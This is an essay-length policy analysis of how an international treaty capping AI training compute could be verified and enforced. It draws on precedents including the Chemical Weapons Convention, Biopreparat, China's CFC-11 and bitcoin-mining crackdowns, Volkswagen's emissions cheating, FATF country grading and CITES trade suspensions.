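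The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Under Article 3(2) of its AI convention, a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities will respect international law and democratic institutions (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty. Human-rights law still applies to activities exempt under Article 3(2), and the Council of Europe's explanatory report limits that exemption to activities that really concern national security. The phrase "blanket exemption", used in Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), is therefore slightly too strong. However, human-rights law does not limit the size of a training run, so the same safeguard would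 do almost nothing in a treaty like MIRI's.

Section 307 of the American chemical weapons Act is narrower. It lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The government must still obey the ban on chemical weapons and declare relevant sites. The clause was still in the US Code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *National Security Exception*. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state limit what inspectors see during a challenge inspection, but not turn them away. A refusal could therefore be legal under American law and still breach the treaty. No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection of any country, so the clause has not been seriously tested.

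The Additional Protocol widens the IAEA's access to nuclear sites and information. The American version, in force since 2009, excludes access to activities of "direct national security significance" and to associated places and information, and the United States decides when the exclusion applies. The exclusion matters less because the NPT allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors would not be checking that it had none even with full access. That reasoning would not justify a similar exclusion in an AI treaty that bound every party equally.

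### How a company can move behind an exemption

A developer that wanted to exceed a training limit could look for a defence customer, and many developers already have one. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In June 2025 Anthropic announced models for national-security agencies, for use only by people who work in classified settings. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its models on the department's classified network.

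These contracts mainly concern the use of models the companies had already developed, so they do not show that anyone is hiding a training run. The sums are also modest. A $200 million contract is about 0.4% of the annual revenue rate Anthropic reported in May 2026. Vogiatzoglou doubts that building separate systems only for national security would be profitable, and for ordinary sales she is probably right. The incentives change if the government pays for the training run or promises protection from the regulator.

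The exemption could also apply to a building. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on computing for US government customers, which would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its top-secret, secret and unclassified services. Just 1% of that capacity could power 13,000 H100s, at about a kilowatt per chip. Those chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 21 hours on MIRI's assumptions. If officials treated the whole site as classified, a treaty inspector could not tell whether that 1% was being used to translate intercepted messages or to train a forbidden model.

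A government could also own the computer itself. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers at the three American nuclear-weapons laboratories. Los Alamos later moved the machine to a classified network. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia processors of the same generation as the H100, enough to reach MIRI's ceiling in about four and a half days. The laboratory uses it for scientific work, and no public evidence suggests otherwise, but a national AI agency would need security clearance to check how it is used.

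A company could also change its plans after a training run and put a military model to civilian use. The AI Act deals with this reasonably well, because it covers a military system once someone uses it for civilian purposes. A limit on training cannot take effect that late, because the model already exists. A treaty should therefore apply its ceiling according to the size of the run, whoever the customer is.

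Some developers limit how military customers can use their models. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The dispute shows that a company can refuse its government, but the government can punish it and turn to a competitor, so a treaty could not depend on companies to restrain the ministries that pay them.

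### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of a treaty that had no national-security exemption. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons outright, and the Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. Around the time the convention took effect in 1975, Soviet leaders were building up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Its institutes did some civilian work but also developed weapons from plague, anthrax and smallpox.

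Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, estimated that it had employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites. The defence ministry supervised the weapons work and also ran its own laboratories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from one of these in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many foreign scientists believed them.

The decisive information came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. The American and British governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev for access. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, where their hosts denied making weapons. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Alibek moved to the United States the same year. Russia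 never opened its military biological laboratories to the American and British teams.

Biopreparat had operated for about 15 years before Pasechnik left. If it employed 30,000 people throughout, an overestimate because the staff grew over time, it produced one decisive defector in 450,000 person-years. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 500 staff would have about a 0.6% chance of producing such a defector in five years. The comparison is rough, because the Soviet Union made it unusually hard for scientists to leave and other evidence had already made Western governments suspicious. But it is a reason not to rely on whistleblowers alone, particularly in a closed country.

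Biopreparat also shows that deleting the exemption from a treaty would not be enough. The Biological Weapons Convention banned the work but gave no one the right to inspect it. Inspecting only military bases would not be enough either, because the Soviet government had put much of its programme in civilian institutes. An AI register would have to cover every large group of chips the state controls, including those in universities, hospitals and weather centres.

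### Managed access and cleared inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention is meant to protect secrets at a site without exempting it from inspection. Under a procedure called managed access, the host government can remove papers, cover equipment and switch off computer screens before inspectors enter. It can limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It can also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them. If the host withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

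Inspecting servers at random could work well for AI because a large training run uses many machines at once. Suppose a military data centre has 1,000 servers, and 125 of them are carrying out a forbidden run. Inspectors who examined 20 servers at random would have about a 93% chance of choosing at least one of the 125. They would need to establish whether that server was working with a large group of others and for how long, but they would not need to read the data on it.

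The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection timetable would be too slow for AI, since the host government may wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. In that time, 10,000 H100s could finish nearly four training runs at MIRI's proposed compute limit. Managed access to a data centre would therefore require tamper-resistant logs or meters that were already recording before the visit.

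Article VII(5) of the MIRI draft provides for lighter verification protocols at sensitive sites. How light they could safely be depends mostly on the number of chips. A site with 16 H100s would compute so slowly that inspectors could largely leave it alone, but a site with 100 could exceed the ceiling three times a year. Above that size, a protocol would have to account for total computation even if it kept the purpose of the work secret. Inspectors might also limit the capacity of the cables between groups of servers, so that the site could run existing models but could not easily train a large new one.

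Some governments prefer to use their own inspectors. Since 1988 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent American agency, has sent staff with security clearances into the Energy Department's weapons plants. The board publishes recommendations but can't fine the department or close a plant, and the energy secretary may reject its advice. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting the board's access. Congress strengthened the board's legal right to enter the plants the following year, which suggests that internal inspectors need political support from outside the ministry they inspect.

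An AI agency could have a similar branch that could also stop a training run. This would solve the domestic problem of clearance, but China would have little reason to trust an American inspector's assurance about an American laboratory, or the reverse. A treaty would probably need both cleared national inspectors to examine the work itself and foreign inspectors to check the number of chips and the total computation under managed access.

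### The case for exemptions

Governments have real secrets to protect. An inspector who learned how many chips an intelligence agency used, and when, might work out which codes it was trying to break. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and count this among the drawbacks of their agreement. The states that matter might also refuse to join a strict treaty. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention only with conditions, and it might have rejected the treaty without them.

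The Council of Europe negotiations complicate this argument. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) found that American officials had wanted the convention to cover national security. They reasoned that states with poor human-rights records, such as China, would then have to accept limits on their security services or stay out. The EU's member states had not authorised the European Commission to negotiate on the subject, and the Americans eventually gave way. Some countries may therefore join a treaty only if it includes an exemption, while others may oppose one. The American strategy would be counterproductive for an AI treaty that needs China as a member.

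Civil-society groups objected to the exemption in the Council of Europe's convention. ECNL (2023), a European civil-liberties non-profit, argued that international law already allows governments to restrict rights for national security if the restrictions are set out in law, necessary and proportionate. A general exclusion would let them avoid that test. An AI treaty could apply similar conditions by requiring a government to state which site it wants to protect, which information it is withholding and why a lighter inspection would not be enough.

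The objection is stronger still for a limit on training. Military and intelligence agencies have money, electricity, guarded buildings and the power to classify evidence, so a full exemption would free the organisations best able to break the limit. It would also undermine the bargain between the main parties, the United States and China. Each fears a secret project run or protected by the other's government at least as much as one run by a disobedient company. If an American president could refuse an inspection on his own judgment, China's leaders would demand the same right, and neither side could rely on the other to observe the limit.

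Exemptions limited to disclosure are much easier to defend. A government could keep the purpose, data and results of its work secret while accepting the ceiling and a count of its chips. If it refused an inspection, the treaty could require it to switch off the chips at that site until both sides agreed on another way to check them.

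## Whether authoritarian states police AI firms more reliably

Many people assume a one-party state would find it easier to enforce an AI treaty. Its leaders can order a company to stop without waiting for a new law or a judge's warrant. They can also end an executive's career, bar him from leaving the country or detain him. A company that expects such punishment has little reason to challenge a regulator in court.

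The case for democracies rests on people the government does not control. Journalists, opposition politicians, campaign groups and whistleblowers can expose a violation, and independent courts can make officials obey the law. This matters most when the government is the violator or is protecting a company it favours.

The two arguments are largely about different tasks. Officials need power to halt a company they have already identified, but they need information to find a violator nobody has reported. They also have to convince other governments, which will want evidence they can check for themselves. A state can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. China is the authoritarian state that matters most to an AI treaty, and it has a long record of regulating technology companies.

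### How China regulates AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is both a government regulator and an office of the Communist Party. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to register them within ten working days of launch. Since 2023, providers of generative AI that could have similar influence have also had to pass a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions and requires at least 90% of the model's answers in a sample to be acceptable. Much of the test concerns political content. Officials learn from it how a model will answer the public, but not how much computation the developer used to train it.

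The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any firm with at least three party members. In 2021 a state-backed company also took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. These arrangements should give officials earlier warning of a company's plans than Western regulators get. But the party members are usually employees whose pay and promotion depend on the firm, and there is little public evidence of how often they report violations.

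The newest rules concern chatbots that imitate a human companion. The CAC and four other departments published them on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, and they took effect on 15 July. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* describes concern about emotional dependence and manipulation, particularly among children and older people. The rules took effect 200 days after the first public draft, much faster than the EU's AI Act, which took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, but still longer than the 120 days that MIRI's draft treaty allows for consolidating chip clusters.

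China's rules on AI services that offer emotional interaction apply to services offered to the public in China, Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. The December 2025 draft excluded companies' internal use and products for overseas users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. A limit on training would apply mainly to internal work, where China's AI rules are least developed. Ethics measures from March 2026 come somewhat closer to covering this work because they require outside experts to review certain high-risk projects. However, Latham & Watkins describes these projects as activities affecting human behaviour, emotions or health, and a large training run need not fall into any of those categories.

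### Stopping a company by name

The technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022 is the best evidence that China can control its largest companies. In late October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. Trading was due to begin in two days, and the listing would have raised more than $34 billion. Ma then disappeared from public view for nearly three months.

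Chinese regulators opened a competition case against Alibaba in December 2020 and fined it 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in April 2021. Alibaba did not appeal. The European Commission took almost seven years to investigate Google's shopping service and fine the company €2.4 billion, and the appeals lasted another seven years.

Chinese regulators reportedly urged the ride-hailing company Didi to delay its New York listing, but it went ahead on 30 June 2021. Within four days the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. A year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan. Didi evidently misjudged how seriously to take an informal request, so even in China a company may not obey until officials issue a formal order.

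These cases show that the Chinese government could probably stop a known AI developer within days, but they are weaker evidence that it would choose to. Many investors read the Ant decision as punishment for Ma's speech, and officials eased the campaign in 2022 as the economy slowed. A government that regards AI developers as essential to its rivalry with the United States would have strong reasons to spare them.

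Democracies can also act quickly when a regulator has the necessary legal power. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy within about a day and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. The American letter to Anthropic in June 2026 had a similarly rapid effect, although its legal basis was doubtful. China's advantage is that its officials do not need to find a law that fits, and a company cannot expect to win a lawsuit against them.

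### Local officials and bad news

Beijing relies on provinces and cities to carry out most of its rules, and they have other goals. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) found that provincial leaders were more likely to win promotion when their economies grew quickly. Victor Shih and colleagues (2012) found that connections mattered more than growth for reaching the party's highest ranks, so the incentive to pursue growth may be weaker than once thought. But local governments still need tax revenue and jobs. Several Chinese cities have given AI start-ups vouchers that pay part of their computing bills, and an official who subsidised a company's training run would have a reason not to report it.

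The central government often responds with campaigns, sending inspectors everywhere for a few months and demanding visible results. Campaigns can overcome local resistance, but factories may close for the inspection and reopen afterwards. A treaty ceiling on AI training would need enforcement every day, because a developer can finish a training run between campaigns.

Local officials also conceal failures from their superiors. Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang (2014) found that about half of the Chinese cities they studied reported suspiciously many days just below the pollution limit for a "blue-sky day" between 2001 and 2010. The central government later installed automatic monitors that sent readings directly to Beijing. Reported levels of one pollutant then rose by 35%, although the air had not become dirtier, according to Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2022). Tamper-resistant meters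 on chips would therefore help China's leaders learn what their own officials were hiding, as well as reassure the United States.

### Banned CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas once common in insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required every country to stop making it by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

American government scientists who measure CFC-11 at remote sites found that its concentration fell only about half as fast after 2012 as in the previous decade (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*). The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, which pointed to a northern source. In autumn samples from Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial chemicals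 from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had increased by 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000. They cautioned that changes in the upper atmosphere might have made the increase look up to twice as large as it was.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to look for the source of a global rise in CFC-11 emissions. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Too few stations operate near other possible sources to trace the rest, so other countries may have contributed without being blamed.

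A campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, bought chemicals from Chinese suppliers and found CFC-11 in the mixtures used to make foam. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes the group's theory that the phase-out of a legal substitute had raised the substitute's price and made the banned CFC-11 attractive again. Factory managers told the group that inspections were rare and they could easily hide the evidence, according to UPI's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions*.

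At a treaty meeting in July 2018, China's delegates denounced a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, as baseless. But within weeks the Chinese authorities had found CFC-11 at one of the 19 companies the group had named and uncovered two illegal producers, according to a Chinese embassy letter quoted in the group's *Illegal CFC-11 production*.

The UN Environment Programme's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) gives the government's own account of what followed. Between August and October 2018, officials inspected 1,172 companies nationwide and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about 233,000 yuan ($34,000) each. By May 2019 they had also destroyed three hidden production sites. Ten chemical companies set up a fund that offered informers up to 500,000 yuan, more than twice the average fine.

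Inspectors seized about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at these sites, little more than two days' worth of the extra emissions from eastern China. Yet later measurements showed that emissions had fallen sharply.

| Period | World emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7.2 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 69 | About 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5.0 |

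The crackdown probably caused much of the fall in CFC-11 emissions, but the timing does not match exactly. In eastern China, emissions of two chemicals linked to making CFC-11 fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. An earlier campaign against small polluting factories in northern China may have helped. The government also placed resident inspectors at all 16 plants that made the main raw material for CFC-11 as a by-product. Monitoring this bottleneck was sensible, much like monitoring chip factories, but it began only in June 2019.

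Montzka called the episode "a major test of the Montreal Protocol, and it appears to have passed", as quoted by CIRES, a research institute in Colorado. The result is more mixed for domestic enforcement. China acted quickly, ending the violation within about a year of the first public evidence, but it had lasted for around five years and foreigners discovered it.

Yang's explanation for the delay applies closely to AI. China had concentrated production of ozone-depleting chemicals in about 50 companies, which officials inspected often and held to strict quotas. The foam makers were numerous, small and much less closely watched. A government could similarly supervise every large AI developer and miss the small computing clusters. Legal reform was also slow, even without an independent legislature to delay it. The government finished revising its rules on these chemicals in 2024, four years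 later than planned.

### The ban on bitcoin mining

China's ban on bitcoin mining is a closer technical comparison with controls on AI chips. Miners run warehouses of specialised computers that compete to guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the winner receives new bitcoins. The number of guesses per second, called the hashrate, measures their computing power. Chinese authorities began closing mines in the spring of 2021 and announced a blanket ban that September.

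| Date | China's estimated share of world hashrate |
|---|---|
| Before the crackdown | About half |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.29% |
| January 2022 | 21.11% |
| October 2025 | 14% |

The first figure comes from The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*, the last from South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025), and the others from Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). *Bitcoin mining* explains why the zero shouldn't be taken literally. Its location data came from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their winnings. The pools reported where their members connected from, but miners can disguise their location by routing their traffic through another country. The same data showed implausibly high shares for Germany and Ireland, where the researchers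 knew of no significant mining.

Miners could hardly have built a fifth of the world's mining capacity in secret between August and September. The researchers think many of them never stopped, but hid behind foreign internet connections when the crackdown began and returned to Chinese ones when they felt safe enough.

The crackdown was very effective at first. Anyone can estimate the whole network's hashrate from the bitcoin system itself, without knowing where the miners are. The hashrate fell to 57 exahashes (57 billion billion guesses) a second on 27 June 2021, less than a third of its level before the ban. Daily estimates are noisy, but a fall that large means a great many Chinese machines did shut down. Much of the equipment then moved abroad, and the network had almost recovered by December.

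Mining later grew again in China. The latest estimates also depend on internet addresses, and the analytics firm CryptoQuant gives a somewhat higher range of 15% to 20%, according to LexisNexis (2025). As a separate check, Canaan, a large maker of mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*.

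China's share of Bitcoin mining is lower than in early 2022, but the amount of mining in the country is higher. The Cambridge figures imply that China contributed about 40 exahashes a second in January 2022. In October 2025 its share was 14% of a much larger network, or about 144 exahashes a second. Part of this growth comes from faster machines, so electricity use will have risen by less.

Much of the new Bitcoin mining is in Xinjiang, a western region with more cheap electricity than it can send elsewhere. Local power companies and data-centre owners may welcome a customer who buys the surplus. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) notes that public data cannot show how much mining each region has. Nor can the data show whether Beijing is unable to find these mines or has stopped caring about them. Xinjiang is among the most heavily policed places in the world,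 which makes indifference quite plausible. A Chinese lawyer quoted by LexisNexis expects the policy to loosen because officials cannot stop mining completely.

Cryptocurrency mining is easier to hide than large-scale AI training. A miner can divide machines among many small sites, since each machine works almost independently and needs little internet capacity, while a large training run usually needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. China's ban on mining is therefore weak evidence about whether the state could find a 10,000-chip data centre, but it suggests that small clusters are hard to find even with a powerful police force. American investigators trying to stop chips reaching China face a similar difficulty, and they have no police powers there.

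### Volkswagen and the democracies

Democracies have missed serious violations for just as long. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. It eventually put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide, and American and European regulators approved them.

A small non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then pressed Volkswagen for an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted to cheating. The violation had lasted about seven years, two years longer than the CFC-11 violation. In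 both cases outsiders discovered the violation by measuring the pollution directly.

Elected governments can also protect their national champions. Volkswagen pleaded guilty over diesel emissions in the United States in 2017 and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, and American courts sent two of its employees to prison. Europe had been far slower to act, even though EU scientists had reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted much more on the road than in tests. A European Parliament inquiry later criticised the Commission and national governments for failing to investigate. The car industry is politically powerful in Germany, where the state of Lower Saxony owns a fifth of Volkswagen's voting shares.

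Volkswagen was politically easier for American regulators to punish because it was foreign, but they have also punished a domestic company for similar conduct. Cummins, an engine maker based in Indiana, agreed in 2023 to pay $1.675 billion over devices that allegedly defeated emissions controls in hundreds of thousands of pickup trucks.

Democracies had an advantage in these cases because researchers could investigate a powerful company and publish their findings without official permission. Chinese scientists and journalists do expose some wrongdoing, but they take a greater risk when it embarrasses the state. A foreign reporter revealed He Jiankui's experiment. Independent researchers would still need a way to detect hidden AI training, which is much harder than measuring a car's emissions.

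Openness works less well against secret government programmes. The US National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001, but documentary proof reached the public only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked a court order. The Soviet Union ran Biopreparat for only a little longer before its first important defector. The aftermath was very different in the United States, where an appeals court ruled the phone records programme unlawful and Congress ended it within two years.

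### Research on regimes and treaties

Studies comparing many countries do not show that either democracies or authoritarian states always comply better with international agreements. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer (2009) examined climate policy in 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. Democracies made stronger commitments, but the effect of democracy on emissions was unclear. Beth Simmons (2000) studied promises not to restrict international payments and found that countries with a strong rule of law kept them more reliably, while democracy on its own did not help.

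Civil society may explain some of the difference. Eric Neumayer (2005) found that human-rights treaties were more likely to improve government behaviour in countries that were democratic or had many active campaign groups. These treaties mostly restrict governments, so the finding is more relevant to secret state laboratories than to disobedient companies.

Authoritarian governments also differ in how much a party or army constrains the leader. Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks (2014) found that governments led by dictators with few such constraints were more likely than other governments to pursue nuclear weapons. A country can move toward this kind of rule without changing its constitution, as power shifts from a ruling party to one leader.

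Research on military alliances is divided on whether democracies keep their commitments more reliably than other governments. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) found that democracies were less likely to break their alliance commitments in wartime. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) concluded the opposite, arguing that changing majorities make democratic promises less dependable. American climate policy offers some support for their argument, because the United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. Chinese leaders would have good reason to ask whether an AI treaty would survive the next American election.

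American leaders would worry more about what they could not see. China repaired some of the damage to its reputation from the CFC-11 emissions by reporting its enforcement in detail and inviting the campaign group it had denounced to discuss improvements in Beijing. According to Yang, it still became a leading suspect when unexpected emissions of another controlled gas, HFC-23, were discovered a few years later.

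Other countries could measure China's CFC-11 emissions from stations in Hawaii, South Korea and Japan without Beijing's permission. Training an AI model releases no such gas, so to monitor it they would need access to Chinese data centres or reliable meters inside them. China would need the same for American data centres, though it could also learn a good deal from American court filings, newspapers and former employees.

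## Measuring and building a state's capacity to enforce

Even if governments cannot inspect each other's data centres, they can review each other's regulators. A treaty body could check whether a country has the laws, staff and track record to stop a forbidden training run before any violation occurs. Governments already accept such reviews in banking and the wildlife trade.

### How FATF grades countries

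The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. It has 40 members, and nine regional bodies extend its reviews to about 200 countries and territories. Its 40 Recommendations resemble the duties in an AI treaty because governments have to impose them on private firms. Banks, for example, must identify their customers, and supervisors must check that they do.

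Assessors give each country two sets of grades. The grades for technical compliance reflect how well its laws and institutions meet each Recommendation. The grades for effectiveness cover 11 outcomes, such as whether supervisors change how banks behave and whether courts convict money launderers. A country that makes companies register their real owners but never checks the entries could therefore get a good grade for its law and a poor one for its results.

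Most assessors are officials from other countries. They read the laws, spend about two weeks interviewing regulators, police and banks, and ask for evidence such as inspection records and convictions. Other governments then debate the draft report before FATF publishes it.

Countries score much higher for having adequate rules than for applying them effectively. FATF (2022) reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But only 10% of the 120 jurisdictions assessed supervised private firms effectively, and while 52% had adequate rules on company ownership, only 9% applied them effectively.

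Part of the gap arises because FATF updated the legal grades when countries passed new laws but took the effectiveness grades from the original evaluations, some of them years old. That lag is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 52% and 9%. A later FATF report found serious deficiencies in how 69% of assessed jurisdictions pursue terrorist-financing cases, according to AML Intelligence's *Majority of countries deficient in countering terrorist financing, FATF reports warns*. FATF has begun a new round of evaluations that puts more weight on results, but it has covered too few countries to show whether the gap has narrowed.

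### The grey and black lists

FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" if they agree to a plan to fix them by set deadlines. It puts the worst cases on a "black list" and asks other governments to apply extra checks or, for some countries, countermeasures. The grey list had 22 jurisdictions in February 2026, and the black list had North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, according to Prabhu Bank's *FATF High Risk Jurisdiction and Jurisdiction under Increased Monitoring* (2026). In June, FATF (2026) added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia.

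Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but banks and investors react to it. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The estimate is uncertain because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors. Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker than others to make terrorist financing a crime. Her result concerns the passing of new laws, which is the easier part of compliance.

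### Box-ticking, poor countries and political bias

FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach, adopting laws without attending to results. Grading effectiveness separately from legal compliance reveals this behaviour but does not stop it. Effectiveness grades also depend more on assessors' judgement than legal grades do, which gives governments more room to lobby.

Poorer states bear much of the harm. Banks may close the accounts of charities, small businesses and money-transfer companies because checking these customers costs more than the bank earns from them. A poor country may also be put on the list because it lacks trained staff. Of the countries that belong only to a regional body, 19% understood and responded to their risks effectively, compared with over 80% of FATF members.

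FATF has responded to some of this. In October 2024 it said it would concentrate its listing process on FATF members, rich countries and countries with large financial sectors, and would give the least developed countries more time. Nyman Gibson Miralis' *About the FATF* says it changed its first Recommendation in 2025 to support access to banking. Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica have attended as guests (FATF, 2025), although guests do not have the powers of members.

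The evidence on political bias is mixed. In 2021 India's foreign minister claimed credit for keeping Pakistan on the grey list, which suggests that rivals try to use the process against each other. But Pakistan left the list the following year after completing its action plan. The list has also included Monaco, Kuwait and Bulgaria, so neither wealth nor EU membership guarantees that a country stays off it.

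Great powers have fared better. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist the country, despite Ukraine's request that it do so. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest grades for transparency of company ownership. It stayed off the grey list, though this may reflect its strong grades in other areas rather than favouritism. The United States later passed an ownership law and received a better grade for its legal rules, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting under the law. Reviewers of AI treaty enforcement would need to reassess a country whenever its government made a change like this.

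### Trade suspensions under the wildlife convention

CITES, the convention on international trade in endangered species, uses a simpler test. Its secretariat checks whether national law lets a government name the responsible authorities, prohibit illegal trade, punish it and confiscate the specimens. Laws that generally meet all four requirements go in Category 1, those that meet only some in Category 2, and those that meet none in Category 3. *National laws for the implementation of the Convention* (2025) lists 117 of the 185 parties in Category 1 as of December 2024, 47 in Category 2 and 20 in Category 3. The remaining party had joined recently and had not yet been categorized.

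A CITES party that does not legislate can receive warnings, followed by a recommendation that other parties suspend commercial trade with it in the species the treaty covers. The suspension takes effect after 60 days unless the party adopts adequate measures or makes substantial progress.

Oman received warnings in 2018 and 2019. In 2020 it reported that a draft law was waiting for approval, and in July 2023 it sent an identical update. The suspension took effect in January 2024, and Oman adopted the law that October. It still had to finish the regulations before the suspension could end.

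Five other countries faced suspension at the same time as Oman. By the end of 2024, Sierra Leone had passed adequate legislation. Congo and Comoros had avoided suspension by submitting drafts, but Comoros then stopped communicating. Dominica and Libya were under suspension and had made no recorded progress. The secretariat also suspected that Mongolia sent reports only to escape suspension.

The threat of lost trade can therefore push some governments to legislate, but it does little where a country has no working legislature or little trade to lose. Djibouti and Somalia have been under trade suspension since 2004. An AI treaty that withheld chips would have the most influence over countries building data centres.

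The CITES secretariat also helps countries write their laws, and between late 2023 and the end of 2024 it provided 64 full analyses or sets of comments on draft legislation. But a Category 1 rating reflects only a country's legislation. The country table in CITES (2025) puts Denmark and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the same category, though their officials differ greatly in what they can do.

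### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar system for AI, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Most of the co-authors came from universities and research institutes, and two worked at Microsoft.

Leading states would first set up their own AI regulators and help other countries do the same. The organisation would then agree minimum standards with them. In one version, each country would license AI developers, models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. MIRI's draft would ban the training runs that this system would license.

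The organisation would next check whether a country had adopted the standards and could reliably enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to them. A small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but its government would still have to impose the penalties.

International sanctions often fail because each government prefers that others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making trade restrictions on uncertified countries a condition of certification, so a government that kept trading freely with one would risk losing its own certificate.

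The import ban would be hard to apply to software. A customs officer cannot tell which model helped to design a machine part, and a company may not know which model its supplier used. Restrictions on chips would be easier to enforce, though smuggling would weaken them.

Trager and colleagues cite the rise in FATF compliance from 36% to 76% as evidence that such a system is feasible, though they note that FATF's effect on money laundering is hard to assess. Those percentages measure countries' laws. An AI agency would also have to supervise effectively, so the 10% figure for effective supervision is a better guide, and it is much less encouraging.

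### Who would certify the United States or China

The proposal expects the United States and China to build their own capable regulators. A violation would matter most in these two countries, but the organisation would know least about them because the proposal also keeps international staff away from the leading companies' technical secrets.

If the United States or China were refused a certificate, other members would have to give up that country's AI products, and it could retaliate. Trager and colleagues suggest giving the states with the most advanced AI industries seats on the governing board, which would help persuade them to join but would also let them resist an unfavourable decision. They concede that the departure of a key market could weaken or destroy the stricter form of the agreement.

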